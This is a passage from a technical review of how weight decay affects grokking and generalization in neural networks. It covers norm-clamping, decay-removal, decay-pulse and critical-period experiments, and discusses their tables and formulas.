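The clamp also nearly cancels weight decay. In these runs, decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, and the clamp then multiplies every weight by the factor that restores the norm. A clamped network would therefore behave almost the same with decay set to zero.

Clamping the length of the weight vector still shrinks weights that the training data do not constrain, because when gradient steps lengthen the vector, the clamp scales down every weight to compensate. In effect, clamping is weight decay that adjusts its own strength, which may be why clamped networks go on to generalize.

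Holding the norm below its usual value may just be strong regularization. Truong and colleagues checked this by training networks without a clamped norm, using weight decay between 1 and 8. These networks also generalized sooner and at lower norms, as the clamped ones did, so they do not claim a separate effect from holding the norm low.

They do claim one for norms above the usual value, because no decay setting takes a free network to such slow, high-norm states. However, their comparison included no decay below 1, and elsewhere they report that free networks with a decay of 0.3 generalize at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the clamp at 1.15. Without knowing how long those runs took to generalize, it is hard to tell whether a high norm adds any delay beyond that of weak decay. On a parity task like the one Pearce and colleagues used, they found that clamping the norm high only reproduced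 the effect of weak decay.

The clamp results give clearer evidence about the learning rate. Raising it eightfold shortened the time to generalize by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the row of the table. Raising the norm by about half, from 0.85 to 1.30, lengthened that time 19-fold at the standard learning rate. Truong and colleagues take this as evidence against the rival account that the effective learning rate controls the delay.

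The effect depends heavily on how long the change lasts. When the researchers rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, and then let training continue freely, the time to generalize stayed within about 15 percent of the control's. When they instead held the norm fixed at values between 0.90 and 1.15 times the usual, the time varied 7.3-fold. After a single rescaling, training soon brings the norm back to where it would have been. They cite a similar result from Rupa (2026), who multiplied the size of an image classifier's internal features by 0.3 or 3 and then let training continue. The features returned to their earlier size, and the transition Rupa was studying came at about the same time as before. A brief pulse of decay could have a weak effect for the same reason.

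### Networks with normalization layers

Clamping the norm of weights that feed into normalization layers should matter less because of scale invariance. Truong and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer with layer normalization. The model's total weight norm when it generalized varied with the amount of training data. Only the output layer, which comes after the last normalization, had a nearly constant norm at that point. Clamping the norm of that layer, or of any other single group of weights, changed the time to generalize by at most a factor of about two.

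Removing the normalization from the same transformer restored the clamp's effect. The median times at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.20 times the usual norm were 718, 6,608, 73,966 and 99,920 steps. The exponent was about 15, so a 10 percent larger norm multiplied the time by more than four. Stopping at 30,000 steps would again have made a delay look like prevention when the norm was 1.15 times its usual size.

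*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* gives similar evidence. In its transformer, which has layer normalization, re-initializing attention heads changed how they later specialized, but reducing the weight norm by a matching amount did not.

These results are hard to reconcile with the freezing experiment, where none of the frozen runs generalized even though that transformer also had layer normalization. One possible reason is that the freezing experiment constrained all the weights at once, including the output layer, while the clamp on the normalized transformer constrained one group at a time. Another is that the frozen norm was far higher relative to its usual value. No experiment in either study distinguishes between these explanations.

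For networks without normalization, the clamp strongly supports the claim that the change affects the outcome. It doesn't test whether the response depends on the network's state, because every clamp began at the same stage of training. The result is discouraging for the third claim. Networks generalized at every norm from 46 to 71, so you can't tell from weight size alone which kind of solution a network has.

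### Removing decay after generalization

The opposite experiment starts from a network that has already learned the rule. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained a small transformer to give the number of parentheses still open at each position in a string. With a weight decay of 1, the network generalized from only 50 training strings between steps 600 and 1,400, but it never generalized without decay. Across this task and three other families of tasks, all 24 runs with decay generalized and none of the 24 without decay did.

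From a checkpoint taken after generalization, Xu continued training with four different decay settings:

| Weight decay after generalization | Test accuracy | Linear probe $R^2$ | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

Removing weight decay lowered test accuracy by 0.009, and halving it lowered accuracy by 0.010, so a drop of this size may be noise. The network kept the general solution even though its weight norm more than doubled.

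Removing weight decay did affect how the network stored its information. A linear probe estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. With decay unchanged, the probe recovered 85 percent of the variation ($R^2$) in the number of open parentheses, and without decay it recovered 99 percent. A small neural network used as a probe recovered 99 percent under every setting, so the information was always present, and decay only made it harder to read with a weighted sum.

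This shift in encoding doesn't look like a sign of a general solution, because Xu's memorizing networks, which had trained without decay from the start, also had an easily readable encoding, with a linear $R^2$ of 0.95. Removing decay therefore made the general network look more like a memorizing one on this measure, while its test accuracy stayed high. The probe's result seems to depend on how much decay the network has recently had.

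Xu's result and the experiment at memorization together suggest that the effect of removing decay depends on the network's state. Removing decay at memorization left test accuracy at chance, whereas keeping it led to near-perfect accuracy. Removing it after generalization barely changed test accuracy. The theories predict this difference, but the two experiments used different networks and tasks, so they support the second claim only indirectly. A direct test would remove decay from the same network before and after it generalizes.

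Even a clear result would have little practical use. As in the two-weight example, the contrast comes entirely from the control, so an experimenter would have to wait for the control to generalize, and by then could already answer the question from its test accuracy.

### Late collapse in long runs

A general solution may not last without weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, much longer than usual. They set weight decay to zero and started with weights eight times their normal size, which tends to produce grokking. The network had fitted its training images by step 100,000 at the latest. Test accuracy then rose, peaked at around one million steps, and fell to about 0.5, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

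Test accuracy stayed above chance, which is 0.1 for ten digits, though Prakash and Martin describe the drop as a collapse to chance. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped only slightly. They also report a late collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

When the digit network's accuracy peaked, the strongest pattern in its first layer's weights was a smooth ring, a shape common to many digits. After accuracy collapsed, the pattern resembled a particular digit, something like an 8. Prakash and Martin take this to mean that the network had begun to memorize individual training examples again.

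This qualifies Xu's finding that the learned rule survives without decay. Xu's network generalized within 1,400 steps, while the digit network took about a million steps to peak and then declined over millions more. A decline that slow could easily go unnoticed in a short continuation. But the digit network was trained without decay from the start, so its collapse is not a response to a mid-training change. Comparing whole runs suggests only that decay protects a general solution in the long term.

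The collapse also makes it harder to classify networks by their accuracies. A network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may not have learned the rule yet, or may have learned it and then lost it. Adding weight decay might help in the first case but be too late in the second.

### Generalizing without decay

The digit network also shows that a network can generalize without shrinking its weights. It had no weight decay and its weight norm rose during training, yet its test accuracy improved long after it had fitted the training images. Golechha had reported the same combination in 2024.

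In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) also found generalization without weight decay in modular arithmetic, but only when a network learned partly from another network. They first trained a "teacher" network until it learned addition modulo 113. A new "student" network then learned addition modulo 107, partly by imitating the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. The student generalized without decay while its norm grew, even when it trained on just 20 percent of the pairs. Networks trained without a teacher on 30 percent of the pairs generalized within 15,000 steps only with decay.

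Singh and colleagues conclude that neither decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking. Their experiment shows that a network can reach a general solution while its weights grow, but it is weaker evidence about how a network finds the rule without a teacher, because the teacher's probabilities contain information about the rule that the answers alone do not.

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved that grokking occurs without weight decay or a teacher in a simple model with two kinds of input. One input, the core feature, always gives the correct label but has a very small size $\varepsilon$. The other $d$ inputs are pure noise. If $d$ is only a little smaller than the number of training examples $n$, the noise inputs can fit most of the training labels by coincidence. The model quickly learns to use them, which amounts to memorizing.

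It learns the core feature slowly, because that feature is small and its weight is a product of two numbers that both start small. Let $c$ be the core feature's contribution to the output, where $c = 1$ means that it accounts for the label completely. In suitably scaled time $s$, it follows

$$\frac{dc}{ds} = c\,(1 - b - c), \qquad b = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-d/n)}, \qquad s = 2\varepsilon\,(1-d/n)\,t$$

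Without weight decay, $b$ is zero and $c$ climbs toward 1. As $c$ grows, less of the label is left to fit with the noise inputs, so their weights shrink and test accuracy rises. With decay, $c$ stops at $1-b$, so some of the noise remains.

In one of Gning and Dohmatob's examples there are 400 training examples, 360 noise inputs and a core feature of size 0.01. Reaching 95 percent test accuracy then requires $c$ to exceed about 0.83. If $c$ starts at 0.01, the formula gives these times:

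- With no decay, the model gets there at about $t = 3{,}100$.
- With a decay of 0.0001, it takes until about $t = 3{,}900$.
- With a decay above roughly 0.00017, it never gets there.

In this model, decay lengthens the plateau or makes it permanent, whereas in the theories based on shrinking weights it shortens the plateau. Raising decay during a plateau could therefore speed up or delay generalization, depending on what is causing the plateau. The network has memorized its training data in both cases, so the direction of the effect can't be used to test for memorization.

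The model is much simpler than a real network. Its core feature is present from the start and only has to grow, while a network trained on modular addition must first learn its features. Still, the model shows that a long plateau can have a cause other than the time weight decay takes to remove the memorized solution.

### How much depends on the settings

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often transformers with about 12,000 weights grokked addition modulo 10 at different weight decay strengths, training on 80 of the 100 possible pairs. Ootani counted a run as having grokked if its best test accuracy reached 70 percent. The share of runs that grokked was 20 percent with no decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.

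Ootani reports ten seeds per setting, which can't produce a rate of 27 percent. That figure matches another experiment in the paper, which had 81 successes in 300 runs at the same weight decay. Chance could easily produce the difference between 20 and 27 percent, but not the rise to 90 percent or the fall to zero.

The speed at which weight decay shrinks the weights explains part of this pattern. With a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay of 0.01, the shrinkage time $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is about 33,000 steps. Ootani's runs lasted about 7,500 steps at most, so a decay of 0.01 had little time to shrink the weights and should behave much like no decay. With a decay of 0.1, the shrinkage time is about 3,300 steps, which fits within the run.

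A decay of 1 gave a rate of zero in Ootani's network but worked in the freezing, clamp and parentheses experiments, so the effect of a given decay may not carry over from one experiment to another. Raising decay from 0.1 to 1 in Ootani's network might well harm it, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 would probably help. Ootani fixed the decay from the start of each run, so the rates don't show what a change after memorization would do.

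If success requires 80 percent test accuracy instead of 70, the rates become 20, 17, 70 and 0 percent. The overall pattern remains, but the success rate at the best setting drops by 20 points.

Small computing differences also changed the outcomes of individual runs. Ootani trained 300 networks twice at a decay of 0.01, with the same starting weights, data split and batch order. Only the number of processor threads differed, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding. This changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 networks, though the total number that grokked was similar, at 74 under one setting and 81 under the other. At a decay of 0.1, switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 networks.

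Such flips matter less in Truong and colleagues' freezing experiment, where every control generalized and every changed run stayed at chance accuracy. In a network like Ootani's, a branch and its control would have different outcomes about one time in six because of rounding alone.

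## Can brief changes in weight decay reveal progress before test accuracy does?

The freezing and clamping experiments began at a single stage of training. Lin and Wang, in a paper whose first version was titled *Canalization Before Generalization*, tested whether the response changes as training goes on. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay in small networks at hundreds of points along the plateau and recorded how much each pulse shifted the time of generalization. Other researchers had already applied regularization for limited periods at different points in the training of image classifiers, but grokking adds a long plateau to scan.

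### The pulse experiment

Lin and Wang used three tasks. In parity matching, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and predicts whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). In sparse parity, it receives fifty binary digits, and the answer depends on only three of them. The third task is addition modulo 67. Every training step uses the whole training set, so one epoch is one step.

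Each scan starts when the control reaches 100 percent training accuracy. It moves forward 25 epochs at a time and stops 1,000 epochs before the control reaches 95 percent test accuracy. At each start time $t_0$, the researchers load the full saved state into ten branches. They raise weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 in five branches and lower it by the same amounts in the other five. After 500 epochs, they return weight decay to its normal value and continue training each branch until epoch 40,000.

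The response, $\Delta T$, is the time at which the branch's test accuracy first reaches a threshold, such as 90 percent, minus the time at which the control's does. It is negative when the branch reaches the threshold first.

| | Parity matching | Sparse parity | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 304 | 550 | 570 |
| Normal weight decay | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Largest change in decay | 5% | 17% | 12.5% |
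| Runs | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| Start times | 8,119 | 8,975 | 6,832 |
| Branches | 81,190 | 89,750 | 68,320 |

That makes 70 runs, 23,926 start times and 239,260 branches.

The pulses are small. At the learning rate of 0.001, the largest increase makes an idle weight about 12 percent smaller than it would otherwise be. The delay formulas for grokking give a rough idea of what to expect. If a network generalizes once it has received a fixed total amount of decay, a pulse of length $\tau$ on top of a normal decay $\lambda_0$ should shift generalization by

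$$\Delta T = -\,\tau\,\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\lambda_0}$$

In parity matching, the largest increase would bring generalization forward by 500 × 0.25 / 5 = 25 epochs, and the smallest by 5. The formula doesn't include the start time, so larger increases should produce larger responses throughout the plateau.

### Responses fall into order partway along the plateau

In one parity-matching run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95 percent test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Lin and Wang tested weight decay pulses at 331 start times in this run, using 3,310 branches. For pulses that started before about epoch 5,000, they found no stable relationship between the resulting shift and the pulse's size or even its direction.

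Starting between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, increasing weight decay made the network generalize earlier and decreasing it made the network generalize later, with larger changes having larger effects. When this pattern first appeared, the control's test accuracy was still at chance, and it would not reach 90 percent for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

To compare runs, Lin and Wang measured how close the responses to five pulses of the same sign come to a straight line. They used the squared correlation $R^2$ between pulse size and shift. Shuffling five responses at random gives an average $R^2$ of 1/4, so they rescaled the score to make that value zero:

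$$R^2_{\text{corr}} = \frac{R^2 - 1/4}{1 - 1/4}$$

Suppose the five increases, from the smallest pulse to the largest, shift generalization by −20, −45, −60, −85 and −100 epochs (these numbers are invented). The corrected score would be 0.99. If the shifts were instead +300, −150, +40, −700 and +90 epochs, the score would be −0.12, even though most of these shifts are much larger in size.

The average score over the 30 parity-matching runs rose during the plateau and came close to 1 near its end, whether weight decay was increased or decreased. Sparse parity and modular addition showed the same change from disorder to order, but the timing and details differed.

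The score does not depend on the sign of the effect, so it would also be high if more decay reliably delayed generalization. Readers have to look at the response maps to see that the direction is right. The average also excludes any start time at which one of the five branches never reached 90 percent, which removes some of the most disruptive pulses.

A score can rise because the steady effect of decay grows or because the scatter around it shrinks. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances early in training can grow into large differences later, and grokking networks can be extremely sensitive. When Ootani changed only the rounding, a network's best test accuracy moved by 0.17 on average. An early pulse may therefore have a modest, consistent effect on timing from the start, hidden by much larger accidental shifts.

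An extra branch at each start time, with normal decay and only a tiny random disturbance to its weights, could separate these explanations. If generalization time varied widely among the branches started early in the plateau but hardly at all among those started later, the ordering would mostly reflect falling sensitivity. Lin and Wang's ten branches all change the decay, so they don't directly measure this variation.

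### Late pulses lead to the same region

Lin and Wang also compared the weights of each branch with those of its control, taken when each first reached 95 percent test accuracy. They computed the test loss at 51 points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier fell toward zero for later pulses. In parity matching, it dropped quickly at about the time the responses became ordered, and barriers stayed larger for stronger pulses. In the other two tasks, the barriers had less structure early on but also approached zero late in the plateau.

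The timing shifts remained ordered after the barriers had almost vanished. An early pulse could send the network to a different region of weight space, while a late one mostly changed how soon it reached the same region. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. A push near the top can change the ball's path, but further down it only changes its speed. The biologist Conrad Waddington used this picture to describe cell development and called the narrowing "canalization", the source of the paper's first title.

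In several parity-matching runs, many early branches had not reached 95 percent accuracy by epoch 40,000, though their controls had done so before epoch 10,000. Changing the weight decay by at most 5 percent for 500 epochs was enough to cause this delay.

Lin and Wang used three parity-matching runs to check whether late branches just had too little time left to drift away from the control's path. They compared pulses given when the responses first became ordered with pulses given 500 epochs earlier, and tracked the direction the weights moved over the next several thousand epochs. The earlier branches departed from the control's path, while the later ones largely followed it. Both groups had nearly the same amount of training left, so remaining time is unlikely to fully explain the difference. However, the check covered only three runs, and paths that overlap in a two-dimensional projection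 may differ in other directions.

This is the best evidence so far for the second claim, that the response depends on the network's state. Pulses of the same size and length, applied to the same run, had effects that changed in a consistent way along the plateau.

### Weight size does not explain the change

The weight norm doesn't seem to explain changes in the linearity score, even though weight decay acts on the norm directly. In the parity-matching runs, the average norm stayed within about 4 percent of its value at training fit for the whole plateau. Lin and Wang also divided the plateau into slices of 1 percent and checked whether the norm and the linearity score changed together from slice to slice. The median correlation was −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.01). The flat norm is the more convincing result, because slice-to-slice changes are noisy and a weak correlation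 isn't surprising.

The settings support the same conclusion. With a weight decay of 5 and a learning rate of 0.001, an idle weight shrinks to 37 percent of its size every 200 epochs. Almost nothing is left of it after 2,000 epochs, yet these networks stayed on the plateau for at least 5,000. The fading of idle weights left over from memorization therefore can't explain why the plateau lasted so long.

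Lin and Wang suggest that decay and the gradient updates roughly cancel during this period, which keeps the norm steady while decay is still acting on the network. A pulse briefly disturbs that balance. The norm begins its sustained fall only around the time test loss starts to improve.

The flat norm rules out a drift in the total size of the weights, but weight could still move from one part of the network to another. Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory describes such a shift, from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing one. The argument also applies only to parity matching, because in the other two tasks the norm falls more clearly late in training.

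### A different kind of regularization

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. Unlike weight decay, it pulls equally hard on large and small weights and favors solutions in which many weights are zero. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) showed that a small L1 penalty can produce grokking when a solution with few nonzero weights generalizes.

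Lin and Wang also applied their pulses in that setting, using addition modulo 97 and no weight decay. For three random seeds, they mapped the timing shifts and the barriers in test and training loss. The training-loss barrier indicates whether the weights along the straight line between two general solutions still fit the training data, which the main experiment does not show.

Besides using a different penalty, this experiment used far larger pulses relative to the baseline than the main one did, changing the penalty by 15 to 75 percent. It also differed in using 2,048 of about 3,760 training examples per step, which adds gradient noise. And because the L1 penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient, so a pulse of a given size doesn't produce a fixed amount of shrinkage.

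### Is a general solution already there?

In parity matching, other measurements count against the idea that an ordered response shows the network has begun to build the rule. Lin and Wang looked for hidden progress in four runs, using measures adapted from Nanda and colleagues and others. The part of the network's output that matched the parity rule did not help on test examples until about 50 epochs before test loss began to fall. In the last hidden layer, the pattern that corresponds to the full rule stayed near zero for the whole plateau.

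Lin and Wang see this as an advantage of their method, which detects a change thousands of epochs before these measures do. But the measures may be flat because there was no partial rule to find. They can't confirm this, since they test for the finished rule, and the network could have worked out whether each number is even or odd without yet combining the two results. Either way, the pulses show when a change occurs in how the network trains, and other evidence would be needed to show that the change is progress toward the rule.

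A simple model shows how the two can come apart. Gning and Dohmatob also analyzed their model, with its one small core feature and many noise inputs, in the case where there are more noise inputs than training examples. The noise can then fit every training label. Once it has, nothing pushes the core feature to grow, and its contribution $c$ to the output only decays:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -2\lambda c$$

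The network ends at 50 percent test accuracy, which is chance. This equation implies that a decay pulse multiplies $c$ by $e^{-2\tau\Delta\lambda}$. The time at which $c$ falls to any given level therefore shifts by $-\tau\Delta\lambda/\lambda_0$, the same shift as in the estimate for grokking networks. The shift is exactly proportional to the pulse, but more decay only makes the network lose its one useful feature sooner.

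An experimenter using Lin and Wang's method would not see this response, because the network never reaches the accuracy threshold. The model still shows that order can arise wherever weight decay drives a slow change, even if that change doesn't lead to a general solution. Lin and Wang connect their result to the slow phase described by Boursier and colleagues, whose theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement on test data.

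### Only networks that generalize can take the test

The response is a difference between two generalization times, so it exists only if both the branch and its control generalize. This seldom happens in parity matching, where only 177 of the 1,000 networks reached 95 percent test accuracy. Lin and Wang also required that a network take at least 5,000 epochs to go from fitting the training data to reaching 60 percent test accuracy, and that its test accuracy rise from 55 to 75 percent within 1,000 epochs. That left 105 networks, of which Lin and Wang scanned the first 30 in order of random seed.

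Sparse parity networks also had to meet the condition that test accuracy never slipped back after reaching 60 percent, and only 24 of about 500 qualified. The results for these two tasks therefore come from an unusual group of runs with long plateaus and clean transitions.

Nearly any starting point gives clear grokking in modular addition, so Lin and Wang used seeds 1 to 16 without screening. The ordering and the falling barriers were especially consistent in this task, and screening can't have created them.

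It doesn't replace a comparison with networks that never generalize, though. Parity matching could provide these networks, because most of the 1,000 fell short of 95 percent. Those that fitted their training data could receive the same pulses at the same epochs, with an outcome that doesn't require generalization, such as test loss at a fixed later epoch. If their responses also became ordered, the ordering would be a feature of long training with weight decay, whereas responses that stayed disordered would support the third claim.

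Work on another early signal shows why this comparison matters. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much the weights depend on the order in which a network trains on two batches. This quantity usually rose well before generalization. But in modular arithmetic, it also grew 30 to 50 times in networks that trained without weight decay and never generalized, which exceeds the tenfold growth where Xu's criterion for a warning begins. Without those controls, one could easily mistake the rise for a sign of coming generalization.

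A signal can also respond to weight decay in the expected direction but fail to distinguish networks that grok from those that don't. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures, at epoch 300, how much weight lies in directions that the training data don't constrain. Among networks trained in the standard way with Adam, every run with decay had a lower value than any run without it, and all the runs with decay generalized. In another family of runs, the values reached 24.9 among networks that grokked and went as low as 18.6 among those that did not, so no single cutoff separated the two groups.

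### The answer arrives late and costs a lot

Like removing decay, this method gives a result only after the control has generalized, which happened around epoch 9,600 in the example run. It can therefore locate the change at epoch 5,500 only in hindsight.

It also takes a lot of compute. In the example run, the branches started at epoch 4,500 on average, about 5,100 epochs before the control reached 95 percent. Even if every branch stopped at about the same time as the control, 3,310 branches would need roughly 17 million epochs, or 1,700 times the length of the original run. Continuing them all to epoch 40,000 takes about seven times as many epochs.

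Most of that computation is needed because the start times are so closely spaced. Ten start times spread over the plateau would need 100 branches and about 50 times as much training as the original run, which is feasible for a network this small.

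## Does weight decay added late improve image classifiers?

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that weight decay helped image classifiers early in training but did almost nothing when it started later. In grokking, by contrast, weight decay drives generalization long after a network has fitted its training data.

They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, to sort small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) or a hundred (CIFAR-100). Most runs lasted 200 epochs. They changed the decay in three ways, at many different epochs, with five runs for each. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

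- **Decay removed.** Removing it after about epoch 100 cost no measurable test accuracy. All-CNN even did slightly better when it lost its decay at epoch 75.
- **Decay delayed.** ResNet-18 ended with about 5 percent test error when decay ran from the start, and about 7 percent when it began at epoch 50. The late start was about as bad as no decay at all.
- **Decay limited to 50 epochs.** Compared with no decay, ResNet-18 gained 1.92 points of test accuracy if the window opened at epoch 0, 1.39 at epoch 25 and 0.24 at epoch 50.

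Golatkar and colleagues call the early stretch of training a critical period, a term from biology for a time in early life when a temporary deficit does permanent harm. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

After every late switch in weight decay, the weight norm kept changing and the final weights ended up in different places, but test accuracy did not improve. The lack of improvement therefore wasn't due to the network being stuck in a poor solution and unable to move. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early decay steers the network into a region with many good solutions, and that it hardly matters which of them the network settles in afterwards.

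Other changes could still improve networks late in training. Golatkar and colleagues repeated the window experiment with data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the training images, and found that it helped about equally whenever the window opened. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made networks about as robust when it started at epoch 180 as when it ran throughout.

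### How much decay is left after epoch 50?

The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 0.97 per epoch, which weakened the decay along with it. The share of the total learning rate that remains after epoch 50 is

$$\frac{\sum_{e\ge 50} 0.97^{e}}{\sum_{e\ge 0} 0.97^{e}} = 0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

The whole run is equivalent to 33 epochs at the starting learning rate. Of these, 7 remain after epoch 50 and 1.5, or about 5 percent, remain after epoch 100.

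The same sum gives the dose of weight decay in each of the three windows. The batch size was 128, or 391 steps per epoch, and the decay coefficient was 0.0005. With momentum of 0.9, decay shrinks a weight that gets no gradient from the loss ten times faster than the rate $\eta\lambda$.

| Epochs with decay | Dose, in epochs at the starting rate | Idle weight left at the end | Gain in test accuracy (points) |
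|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 26 | 0.6% | 1.92 |
| 25–75 | 12 | 9% | 1.39 |
| 50–100 | 6 | 33% | 0.24 |

From the second window to the third, the dose halves but the gain falls to about a sixth. The network may have become less sensitive to decay, or decay may need to reach a certain dose before it helps much.

There is some evidence for such a dose. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, found that the time an image classifier takes to reach its best test accuracy is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, the timescale that also appears in grokking. One of their networks, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, peaked after 0.66 epochs with a learning rate of 0.2 and a very strong decay of 0.01. At Golatkar and colleagues' settings the rule gives

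$$0.66 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.0005} \approx 26 \text{ epochs}$$

The full schedule has 33 epochs at that learning rate, which is enough, but only 7 of them come after epoch 50. This suggests that decay from epoch 50 may have had too little time to work, though the estimate is rough because the networks differ and the rule can be off by several times.

### Is the schedule the whole explanation?

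Golatkar and colleagues tested two other learning-rate schedules, but neither settles whether late weight decay helps. One cut the rate tenfold every 60 epochs and gave similar results. That schedule also concentrates the learning rate early, with 25 percent of the total left after epoch 50 and 4 percent after epoch 100. Weight decay added at epoch 50 gets the equivalent of about 17 epochs at the starting rate, which is more than twice as much as under the original schedule but still less than the estimated 26.

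The other schedule held the learning rate at 0.001 throughout. Test error was almost twice as high as usual, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Summed over 200 epochs, the learning rate equals that of only 2 epochs at 0.1, so weight decay had little effect at any point in the run.

The weight norms are better evidence that late decay wasn't simply too weak to help. Networks with decay windows at epochs 25 and 50 ended with smaller weights than the network with the first window, but they did worse on test images.

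Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, offer an explanation based on the effective learning rate. They reproduced the early and late results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. Without decay, the weight norm grew mostly at the start of training. Early decay prevented this growth, and the norm stayed low afterward. Decay that started at epoch 50 took many epochs to bring the norm down.

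They tested whether the norm was responsible by training networks without decay and rescaling the weights after each epoch to match the norm of a network that had decay. This roughly reproduced the accuracy of each schedule. Because the networks have normalization layers, rescaling the weights mainly changes how much each later step alters the function the network computes.

If so, the timing of those larger steps matters as well as their size. In Golatkar and colleagues' runs, the average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs correlated with final accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the last 100 epochs. The difference is small, and runs with a high early rate often have a high late rate too. The window experiment better separates the effects of early and late rates, because the later windows gave a higher effective rate for most of training but a worse result. Networks without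 batch normalization showed similar critical periods, so the effective learning rate probably isn't the only cause.

Bjorck and colleagues also found that weights barely grew when they shuffled the training labels, which forces a network to memorize. They suggest that early decay might help only on datasets that allow a network to generalize. Other experiments with random labels suggest that weight growth is not a sign of a general solution, although Bjorck and colleagues' results could make it look like one.

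### Starting from memorized random labels

Most of Golatkar and colleagues' networks already classified over 90 percent of test images correctly, so they are poor examples of memorized solutions. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made much worse networks on purpose. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on this set until it had memorized the labels, then trained it on the original images with their true labels.

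They compared these networks with others that started from random weights. In the second stage, some runs used plain gradient descent with small batches, and others added weight decay, data augmentation, momentum or a combination of these. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was essentially 100 percent in every case.

| Added in the second stage | Fresh start | Random-label start | Gain, fresh start | Gain, random-label start |
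|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | – | – |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 2.5 | 27.1 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 8.5 | 33.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 4.4 | 33.0 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 10.5 | 39.3 |

With plain training, the random-label network changed just enough to fit the true labels and kept much of the damage from its bad start. Adding weight decay alone repaired most of that damage, and adding all three changes together repaired the rest. The second stage kept the learning rate at 0.1 for its first 150 epochs, so decay acted at full strength. Even without momentum, decay would shrink a weight that received no gradient from the loss to about 4 percent of its size by the end.

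The gains are close to the evidence the third claim requires. Both kinds of network fit the true labels perfectly under plain training, test accuracy independently shows that one is worse, and the worse one responds about eleven times as strongly to decay. However, a network at 56 percent test accuracy has far more room to improve than one at 85 percent, whatever it has learned. Momentum, which isn't a penalty on large weights, produced an even larger difference, so the response isn't specific to decay. The experimenter also measures the response by test accuracy, which already distinguished the two networks.

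Liu and colleagues also report that the regularized network moved further from its random-label start, with a distance of 12.4 compared with 0.2 for plain training. These figures are the change in the weights divided by the size of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. A network that shrank all its weights to a thirteenth of their starting values, without changing their direction, would score 12. The distance is therefore weak evidence that the regularized network found a different kind of solution, though the network's test accuracy is strong evidence that it did.

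After plain training, weight norms were larger from the random-label start than from the fresh start. In Bjorck and colleagues' experiments, weights grew less with random labels. The training procedures differ in several ways, but the conflicting results make weight growth an unreliable sign of memorization.

Regularization in these runs began at the same time as training on the true labels, before the network had fitted them. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) instead starts from a ResNet-18 that already fits the true labels of CIFAR-10 but classifies only 48 percent of test images correctly. The researchers then trained it with label noise, which adds random errors to the labels during training. Without weight decay or augmentation, the network came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training from scratch.

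Ordinary training with small batches would not have changed that network's weights, because a perfect fit leaves no gradient and no gradient noise. Changing the batch size would therefore have no effect, even though the network has memorized its training data.

### Timing at an equal dose

The CIFAR results may not hold for newer networks. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) argues that much of the early work on weight decay doesn't hold for modern problems such as training large language models. More recent experiments separate the timing of weight decay from its amount by moving a decay window of fixed strength while keeping the learning rate constant.

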